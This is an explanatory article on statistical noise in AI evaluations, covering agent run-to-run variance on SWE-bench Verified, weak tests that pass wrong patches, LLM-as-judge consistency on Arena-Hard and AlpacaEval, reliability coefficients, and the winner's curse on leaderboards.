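| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
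| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. This gap grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of variation. Its median was 1.5 points. The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, and it was 1.5 points or more in four of the six settings at temperature 0.

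Run-to-run noise affects a ranking only when the agents' scores are close. With R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE by half a point. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so one run of each would put DeepSWE ahead about 40% of the time. With nano-agent, the same two models are 32 points apart, too far for a rerun to plausibly change their order.

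The order can also reverse for reasons other than luck. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures and loses by 3.1 at temperature 0. Both gaps are averages over ten runs and are much too large to be due to chance.

For an agent that solves 35% of 500 tasks, the formula for independent pass/fail results gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points in a single-run score. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs therefore accounts for about half of the variance. In the LeetCode experiment, differences between runs accounted for about a quarter of the variance for the median model. The models and temperatures differ, and a standard deviation estimated from ten runs could easily be off by a quarter, but chance probably affects agents' scores more than those of models that write one short program.

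Reruns of a whole ranking are consistent with this. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, includes three runs of eight agents whose average scores range from 12% to 36%. The agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across runs. The top two places and last place never changed, and only neighbours swapped. Kendall's tau between two runs was 0.79 to 0.86, which means two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order.

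Five combinations of model and scaffold appear more than once on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with different submission dates. Liu and colleagues found a median difference of 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, between these repeats. If an unchanged agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average. Most of the 5.4 points therefore probably comes from work teams did on their scaffolds between submissions, which averaging over reruns would not remove.

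### How one word changes a result

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on everything before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, all the later probabilities differ too. The agent then runs a slightly different command, which returns different output, and the model reads that output before it continues.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured where pairs of runs on the same task first differed. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. The split came within the first 1% of the run. Temperature 0 delays the split but doesn't prevent it, because the servers that run the models round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these rounding differences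 can change which one the model picks.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model proposed searching for the Paginator class in one run and checking the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it guessed a file and searched only there, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

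They expect longer tasks to be noisier, since there is more room for a small difference to grow, though they did not test this.

Chance can also help an agent that is allowed several attempts. For a task that an agent solved in c of m runs, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeded is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability that all k succeeded is C(c, k) / C(m, k). The averages of these probabilities over all tasks are called pass@k and pass^k, respectively. DeepSWE with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 15.5% in all five attempts, and 52.9% in at least one of five, though the last figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five patches is right.

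They recommend running every task several times, calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

### How many runs a two-point gap needs

Suppose two agents differ by a true gap of Δ points and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. After n runs of each, the average scores have a variance of σ²/n, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A tester wants the gap to pass the usual 5% significance test, which takes 1.96 standard deviations, and wants this to happen 80% of the time, which takes another 0.84. That gives

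n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the bracket is 2.1 and n is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs, or 9,000 attempts for the pair. For the same gap, each agent would need two runs at the lowest standard deviation in the table, 0.7, and 13 at the highest, 1.8. With a one-point gap and σ = 1.5, each agent needs 36 runs.

With one run of each agent, an observed gap has to exceed about 4.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is two points, the weaker agent will score higher about 17% of the time.

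The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine runs can show that one agent is better at these tasks, but concluding that it is better at similar tasks in general also requires accounting for luck in which tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

### Noise from runs against noise from tasks

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise across many models and tests, using millions of individual marks. Wang's "prediction noise" is run-to-run noise and his "data noise" is task-sampling noise. The total splits exactly into the two:

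variance of a mark = variance across tasks of the model's average mark + average across tasks of the variance between runs

A task a model always passes adds nothing to the last term, and a task it passes half the time adds the most.

For a ranking, the relevant quantity is the gap between two models, A and B, on the same tasks:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

The covariance comes from tasks that are hard or easy for both models, so pairing their results task by task removes that shared part of the task-sampling noise. Averaging over runs reduces the run-to-run noise. Wang calculates the effect of both on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

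| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either step alone cuts the error by a third. Together they cut it by two thirds or more, because the only error left comes from particular tasks suiting one model better than the other.

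Wang also found that, with one run per task, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the models' accuracy and N the number of tasks. At 75% on 500 tasks that is 1.9 points, the same as on the invented leaderboard, where the models shared half of their noise. A gap on SWE-bench Verified would therefore need to be about 3.8 points to be significant. Adjacent entries near the top of the real leaderboard are a little more alike than the formula assumes. Liu and colleagues compared adjacent entries in the top thirty and found that the median pair disagreed on 61 tasks and was one task apart in score. With 61 disagreements, a gap must be about 15 tasks, or 3 points, to be significant. None of the 29 adjacent pairs had a significant gap.

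The leaderboard has one attempt per task, so only the total noise is visible, and we can't tell how much of it additional runs would remove. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, Wang found that task-sampling noise in the gap was typically less than half of the run-to-run noise. On SWE-bench Verified, he compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that task-sampling noise was about a sixth of the run-to-run noise. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) raised the gap from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Two training runs of one model are much more alike than two companies' agents, though, so the MATH500 ratio is safer to use for a leaderboard.

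If the standard deviation of task-sampling noise is half that of run-to-run noise, the choice of tasks accounts for a fifth of the 3.75 square points of variance in a gap. Rerunning the agents can't reduce that part, which has a standard deviation of 0.87 points. The chance of detecting a true two-point gap is then about 48% with nine runs and about 64% with unlimited runs. The 80% calculated above therefore applies only to these 500 tasks, and a claim about new tasks of the same kind would need more tasks as well as more runs.

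Temperature affects how much of the noise comes from rerunning a model and how much comes from the choice of tasks. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a program does, run-to-run noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and task-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A low temperature can therefore make reruns agree better without making a single-run comparison more reliable.

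### Marking the same patches again

All of this assumes the grades are correct. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, regraded the agents' existing patches. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write extra tests for each task, and ran them on the reference patch and on every agent's patch that had already passed. If an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had missed a real fault.

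In one case, an issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two columns. The original test used only data with gaps in both columns at once. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only one column had gaps.

*UTBoost* found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. It also fixed the program that reads the test logs, which had misread test names in 54% of the tasks, and this exposed 79 wrong patches. After removing overlaps, 169 patches had wrongly passed in Verified, compared with 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the same source.

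The corrections changed the rank of 11 of 45 entries in Verified (24.4%) and 18 of 44 in Lite (40.9%). The top two in Verified had scored 55% and 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% once seven of the leader's patches and three of the runner-up's no longer counted as correct. As this suggests, many of the changes were among entries whose scores were already close.

Boxi Yu, who led that work, later led a more aggressive version, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models write patches that looked right but were wrong, and added tests until those patches failed. They strengthened the tests for half the tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty entries. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while the runner-up lost 12 points and took the lead. The researchers counted 30 rank changes within the top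 thirty.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-ABS had new tests that required some quirk of the reference patch, so a correct alternative would fail them. Yu and his co-workers revised or removed these tests before the main count, but the 2,184 rejections still depend on the tests that remained.

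The original tests also reject some correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that people stop using the company's own benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. UTBoost and SWE-ABS regraded only patches that had passed, so they could remove undeserved points but not restore missing ones. OpenAI also found that some solutions had leaked into training data.

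More runs do not fix any of these faults, because the same tests grade every run. Luck still plays some part in whether an agent writes the kind of wrong patch that the tests miss, but agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or none did. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and failed every time on 19 of the 50 tasks, and its five wrong patches for the same task were far more alike than patches for different tasks. The tests caught those wrong patches. The ones that weak tests miss probably recur in the same way, in which case an agent gets the same undeserved point on every run, and averaging over ten runs does not reduce the error.

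### When the marks depend on the machine

The memory and speed of the computer that runs an agent's commands and the tests affect the result. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the AI company Anthropic describes running 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline amount.

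The effect was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Scores were 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they had failed before, because they could install large software packages or run heavy tests. Tight limits therefore favour agents that write lean code, and changing the limit could change the rankings. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the testers have matched and documented their setups. Terminal-Bench's developers adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in 3.0.

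Rerunning on the same machine repeats this kind of error, but averaging runs from different machines or days removes some of it. A planned change of setup is a version effect. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, even though the benchmark kept its name and tasks.

The choice of machine matters most when a benchmark grades speed. Three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, test how well agents can make existing code run faster by comparing each agent's patch with an expert's reference patch. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. They counted how many patches were faster than the original code in all 12 replays, and how many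 of those also met the benchmark's rule for including the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in every replay | Valid by the benchmark's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf does badly because its reference patches hardly change running time. The median change was 0.03%, while a typical task's timings varied by 1.4 points between replays. More replays would average out the timing noise, but would mostly show how little speed-up there is.

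Chen and colleagues compared agents' ranks between benchmarks but did not rank the agents separately on each machine. Eight agents appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs differently, with a Spearman's rho of 0.45. The agent built on GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent at least matches the reference patch. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference speed-up for each task, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios. This mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. A task that matches the reference adds 1 to that sum, while a task at the 0.001 minimum adds 1,000. An agent that matched the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks and was at the minimum on the other would score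 0.33 instead of 1. For the eight agents, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight.

Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule raised rho to 0.76 and cut the number of pairs in disagreement to six. Chen and colleagues also tried raising the floor to 0.5, so that no task could count for more than twice as much as a matched task. This changed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs on SWE-fficiency, though the patches and timings were the same.

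A scoring rule that puts most of the weight on ten tasks also leaves more to luck, much as a ten-task test would. If an agent gets the lowest possible score on one of those tasks in one run but not in the next, its overall score can change severalfold. More runs would average out that luck, but the agents' order would still depend on how heavily the benchmark's makers chose to penalize a single failure.

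## Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval: judging the same answers again

Tests can check a program but not an essay or a piece of advice, so some leaderboards use one language model to grade the answers of others. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, every model answers the same prompts, of the kind people type into a chatbot. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which it beats the baseline, counting a tie as half a win. The first release of Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 has 805. An older benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part prompts and no baseline, and its judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

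### Ten verdicts on the same answers

Testers usually fix the judge to one version, set its temperature to 0 and assume its verdicts are repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this assumption. Ten candidate models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered every prompt once. Each of four judges then marked every stored answer ten times, so any change in a score came from the judging alone.

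| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs, Arena-Hard | The same, AlpacaEval 2 | Average tau between two runs, Arena-Hard | Pairs of runs with a different top three, Arena-Hard | Pairs of runs with a different top five, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.98 | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 0.90 | 51–62% | 38% |
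| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 0.92 | 0% | 53% |

The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties between candidates.

On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs for only 12.5% of the 5,000 comparisons, but within that group two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. If just one of the ten verdicts had differed in each of these comparisons, the disagreement rate would have been 20%, so many of them were close to coin tosses.

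Gemini's leaderboard nevertheless barely changed. Across the 45 possible pairs of runs, no candidate went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it, or the reverse. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and they swapped places in 4 of the 10 runs.

### Why noisy verdicts give a steady table

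If the judge prefers a candidate's answer with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of one verdict between runs is p(1 − p), or half of that. A disagreement rate of 5.29% therefore means an average variance of about 0.026 per verdict. Averaged over 805 prompts, this gives the win rate a standard deviation of 0.57 points from one run to the next. (The true value is slightly lower, since some verdicts only change from a win to a tie.)

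Llama 4 Maverick loses to the baseline and would have to gain more than 10 points, or 18 of these standard deviations, to beat it. But it leads Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.3 points. The gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so their order should reverse in about 36% of runs, which fits the 4 in 10 that Ayyagari saw.

The same reasoning explains Haiku's odd row in the table. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but the candidates in fifth and sixth place were nearly level, and exactly tied in three of the ten runs, so a single changed verdict could determine which of them made the top five.

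The judge's inconsistency also accounts for little of the total noise. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 40% has a standard deviation of 1.7 points if the prompts are a random sample, so the judge's inconsistency makes up only about a ninth of the variance. Ayyagari separated judge noise from prompt-sampling noise with a bootstrap that redrew the prompts jointly for all models. With Gemini as judge, 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbours on Arena-Hard and 4 of 9 on AlpacaEval were too close to separate, and the counts were the same for a hypothetical, perfectly consistent judge. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding the judge's inconsistency made only one more pair too close to separate.

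Random variation in the judge's marks averages out less when a benchmark has fewer answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini mark 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty from the judge alone was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, and *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranks as broad tiers.

Ayyagari's rates are probably too low for a real leaderboard. The candidates wrote each answer only once, so the rates leave out how much their answers vary from run to run. Servers may also have returned stored verdicts instead of judging again. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that this happened at first with 99.8% of its repeat requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Ayyagari did not turn this caching off, and it may explain part of Haiku's consistency.

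### Changing the judge or the baseline

Changing the judge reorders the models much more than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge ordered between 1% and 5% of model pairs differently on average, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about 18% of pairs (a tau of 0.64). However, a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. On AlpacaEval, where the limit had little effect, the tau between judges was 0.87 to 0.96.

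Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's large model beating its small one. With Gemini as judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It may favour its own answers, or the unfinished answers may explain this.

Comparing the judges' rankings with human votes does little to show which judge is best. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 20 strong models and ten judging set-ups. Spearman's rho with the human ranking was between 0.67 and 0.78 for nine of the set-ups, and 0.48 for the tenth, a model trained specially to judge. A typical 95% interval among the nine ran from 0.41 to 0.93.

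The baseline matters about as much as the judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare 22 models in all 231 pairings on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. They checked how well a ranking against a single baseline reproduced the full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the tau was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts could not help to rank the others.

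### KR-20: a coefficient from a single run

Testers often summarise all this in a reliability coefficient. The easiest to compute is KR-20, formula number 20 in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson, which needs only one run of one test. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of K tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

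Here pⱼ is the share of models that pass task j, and s² is the variance of the models' total scores. If all the models were equally good and passed tasks independently, s² would be close to Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and KR-20 close to zero. If some models are better on most tasks, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises. On the invented leaderboard of 500 tasks, the expected s² is 146.9 and the expected Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 47.1, which gives a KR-20 of 0.68, the same as the leaderboard's reliability.

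Anyone can compute KR-20 from verdicts an AI judge has already given, but it cannot separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers, because the same judge marked every cell of the table.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested an LLM judge on 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu built every answer from a known subset of them, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim appeared. In the 180 answers with readable verdicts, it was wrong 4.72% of the time, nearly always by marking a missing claim as present.

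KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so it did not distinguish Haiku from a perfect judge. The close match is partly a coincidence. Random errors at Haiku's rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered in particular answers, which made those answers look consistently better than they were and pushed the coefficient back up.

Zhu then simulated judges with the same 4.72% error rate and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for answers of equal quality to 0.68 for very unequal ones. A judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on answers that varied widely in quality, slightly above the 0.451 of a judge with a 10% error rate on answers that varied less. The same effect appears when models, rather than answers, are far apart or close together in quality.

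Zhu objects on these grounds to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats any model that scores below 0.7 on its reliability measure as not capable enough to judge. That study varies the wording of the judge's instructions, which reveals something about the judge that KR-20 cannot, but its reliability figure still depends on how different the marked answers are. Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on correct marks, and reporting the judge's error rates directly.

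### One coefficient for order, another for level

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles several sources of noise at once by splitting the variance of a single verdict into parts for the model, the prompt, the judge and their interactions. A model × judge interaction means that one judge rates a model higher than other judges do. The table below is an invented example in squared percentage points of win rate. The figure for reruns matches Gemini's rate of changed verdicts on Arena-Hard, and the other figures are only plausible.

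| Source | Variance of one verdict | Left with 500 prompts, one judge, one run | Can it change the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (skill) | 36 | 36 | – |
| Prompt | 500 | 1.0 | No |
| Judge | 9 | 9.0 | No |
| Model × prompt | 1,000 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Model × judge | 4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Prompt × judge | 100 | 0.2 | No |
| Model × prompt × judge | 600 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Rerun | 250 | 0.5 | Yes |

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², counts only the noise that can change the order. Write V for the variances in the first column of numbers, m for model, p for prompt, j for judge and r for rerun. With P prompts, J judges and N runs,

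Eρ² = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mp)/P + V(mj)/J + V(mpj)/(PJ) + V(r)/(PJN)]

The dependability index, Φ, is for absolute levels, so it also counts the noise that moves every model together. This noise adds three terms, V(p)/P, V(j)/J and V(pj)/(PJ), to the denominator. In the example, the noise that affects the order adds up to 7.7, so Eρ² = 36/43.7 = 0.82. The three extra terms add 10.2, so Φ = 36/53.9 = 0.67.

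A reader who only wants to know which model is better can use Eρ². A reader who compares a score with a fixed target, or with another judge's score, needs Φ, because judges can differ a lot in the grades they give. The average MT-Bench grade of Ayyagari's ten candidates was 9.58 with Gemini as judge and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6, so an 8.5 would be below average from Gemini and above average from Sonnet.

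A version of Φ for tests with a pass mark adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to the top and bottom of the fraction. Zhu warns against reading this index as the chance of a correct decision. At a pass mark of five claims out of ten, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 92.8% of answers, but the index was 0.60, and it was 0.54 when calculated from the correct marks.

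The formulas also show how much each change to the design would raise Eρ². In the example, it rises from 0.82 to 0.83 with ten runs instead of one, to 0.89 with ten times as many prompts, and to 0.90 with three judges on the original 500 prompts. The three-judge design needs less than a third as many verdicts as the 5,000-prompt design.

### How many prompts are enough

*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated these variances for judging against a baseline. Four judges compared 12 models with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, seeing the answers in both orders. For the 11 models with complete data, the model × judge variance was about 11 square points, and the variance between models was about 800. One judge and 24 prompts were enough for an Eρ² of 0.93. The models ranged widely, though, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini.

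For comparing models next to each other in the ranking, the smallest gap that a benchmark can detect is more useful, because it does not depend on how far apart the other models are. It equals 1.96 × √(2 × the variance of the noise that affects the order). With one judge it was 19.1 points for 30 prompts, 10.1 for Arena-Hard's 500 and 9.8 for AlpacaEval's 805. Adding prompts beyond 500 hardly helps, because the judge's own preferences set a floor of about 9.2 points. With two judges the gap shrinks to 7.5 points for 500 prompts and 7.1 for 805. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, which by this formula would take two judges and roughly 1,000 prompts to detect.

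These figures treat the judge as one of many that the testers could have used. If a reader only wants one particular judge's ranking, the model × judge term is no longer noise, and the detectable gap with 500 prompts falls to about 4 points. That is roughly in line with Ayyagari's advice to distrust gaps under 3 points on Arena-Hard. Both the floor and the 4-point figure are rough because they come from only 11 models and four judges.

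Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked how many prompts a fixed judge needs to tell two models apart. A prompt helps only if the two models get different verdicts against the baseline, which happened on 45% to 61% of prompts, depending on the baseline. If the better model wins 55% of those prompts, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes 617 of them, or 1,012 to 1,372 prompts in total, compared with the 750 in Arena-Hard 2.0.

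The order of the answers also affects the judge's verdict. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a model won 8.6 points more often when the judge saw its answer first. This advantage varied across models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so it could change their ranking. Ayyagari's main runs always showed the baseline's answer first, so any such bias would be the same in all ten runs, and comparing them would not reveal it.

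### What has to vary before a coefficient can predict new ranks

A coefficient can include something as noise only if it varied in the data. Anything that stayed fixed ends up in the numerator as if it were skill. Kishore points out that if a panel of judges is the whole instrument, their preferences belong in the true score, but the claim then covers only that panel. The invented example uses the formula for reversed pairs to show how much this affects ranks.

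| What differs between the two rankings | Coefficient | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 0.99 | 5% |
| Run and prompts | 0.92 | 13% |
| Run and judge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Run, prompts and judge | 0.82 | 19% |

A tester who reran one judge on stored answers would report a coefficient of 0.99, but the right figure for a new release with fresh prompts and another judge is 0.82. Estimating it requires measuring each variance separately, which takes several judges, many prompts, repeated runs and more than one set of answers from each model. Even then, the coefficient applies only to prompts and judges like those in the data.

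Arena-Hard's own update went further. Version 2.0 changed the prompts, the baseline and the judge, according to Lushtaku and colleagues, and 250 of its 750 prompts are creative-writing requests. The coefficients from version 0.1 don't cover a new kind of prompt, and any of the three changes could explain why a model's rank differs between the two versions. Testers could separate their effects by running the old judge and baseline on the new prompts, as long as the old models are still available. OpenAI is already retiring GPT-4o, which both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard used, according to Lushtaku and colleagues.

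## SWE-bench Verified: how much of the top score is luck

The top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, because the winner tends to have had good luck with the tasks. This effect is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder was often the one who had most overestimated the oil. It matters on SWE-bench Verified because the best entries are only a few tasks apart.

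### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose ten equally good models, each with a true score of 78%, take a 500-task test. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 1.85 points. If the noise were independent across models, the highest score would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above 78%. This multiplier, m₁₀, is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of models.

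Luck that all the models share cannot help one of them to win. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.7, only 30% of its variance is separate for each model. The expected overstatement for N equally good models is therefore

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_N

where σ is the standard deviation of one score's noise and ρ is the correlation. Here it is 1.85 × 0.55 × 1.54, or about 1.6 points. The winner will on average show 79.6% and be no better than the other nine.

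| Equally good models | Overstatement with 500 tasks | Overstatement with 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves how much luck inflates the top score, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Going from ten models to a hundred adds only about a point to the inflation.

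Real models differ in skill, which reduces the problem because a better model can win without much luck. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the formula for this case as √(V(1 − R)) × m_N, where V is the variance of the noise and R is the reliability. In the invented leaderboard of the first section, the noise that could change the order had a variance of 1.875 square points, and the reliability was 0.68. If ten models were drawn from it, the winner's score would be about 1.2 points too high, compared with 2.1 if the models were all equally good. Shrinking the winner's score towards the average, as in the first section, lowers it by the same 1.2 points.

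### Measuring the overstatement by redrawing the tasks

On a real leaderboard, nobody knows the true scores or how many models are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement from the results themselves, in a procedure they call the m-out-of-N bootstrap. For SWE-bench Verified it works like this:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and take every entry's result on each of them.
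2. Rank the entries by their scores on this draw.
3. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score based on 268 tasks is noisier than one based on 500.

The result is the correction for first place. The same steps give corrections for second place, third place and so on, so each correction applies to a position rather than a particular model. Each draw applies to all entries, just as Fama and French used the same random months for every fund.

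When models are equally good, an ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 tasks in step 1, underestimates how much the top score is overstated. An entry's score in a redraw is its full-board score, which already includes luck from the original test, plus new luck from the redraw. Both kinds of luck help decide which entry wins the redraw, but step 3 counts only the new luck, so the method treats part of the original luck as skill.

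If the models are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the method's estimate averages 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true overstatement, where m is the number of tasks drawn and N is the number in the benchmark. An ordinary bootstrap draws m = N tasks, which gives 71%. With a 500-task benchmark, drawing 268 tasks gives 81%, and drawing 12 gives 99%.

Very small draws, though, are so noisy that a clearly better model often loses, and the method then corrects for luck that the leader did not need. Xu and colleagues tested different draw sizes on simulated benchmarks and settled on the number of tasks to the power 0.9, or 268 for 500 tasks. This choice was within 8% of the most accurate one unless all the models were exactly tied.

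The proof that the method works requires the share of tasks in each draw to shrink toward zero as the benchmark grows, but the default for SWE-bench Verified draws 268 of 500 tasks, more than half. The estimated correction for first place rises from 1.12 points with 268 tasks to 1.91 with 12. In all 14 benchmarks studied, the default gave the smallest correction of the six draw sizes tested, so the published corrections are more likely to be too small than too large when the leaders are close.

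### The top of the board in February 2026

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 27 February 2026 had 173 entries. Two tied for first place at 79.2%, both scaffolds running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The correction for luck was 1.12 points for first place and about 0.7 for second. Xu and colleagues gave each of the tied leaders the average, 0.90, which lowers their scores to 78.3%. The third entry, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, scored 78.8%, and its correction of 0.60 lowers that to 78.2%. This narrows its gap to the leaders from 0.4 points to 0.1.

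The same redraws show how uncertain the ranks are. Xu and colleagues count how often each entry lands in each position. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third entry in 26.4%. The paper also gives each entry a rank interval, the range of places left after cutting off the top and bottom 10% of its results.

| Place on the board | Score | Correction | 80% rank interval |
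|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 0.60 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 77.4% | 0.69 | 2 to 13 |
| 5–7 (tied) | 76.8% | 0.63 | 3 to 15 or 16 |

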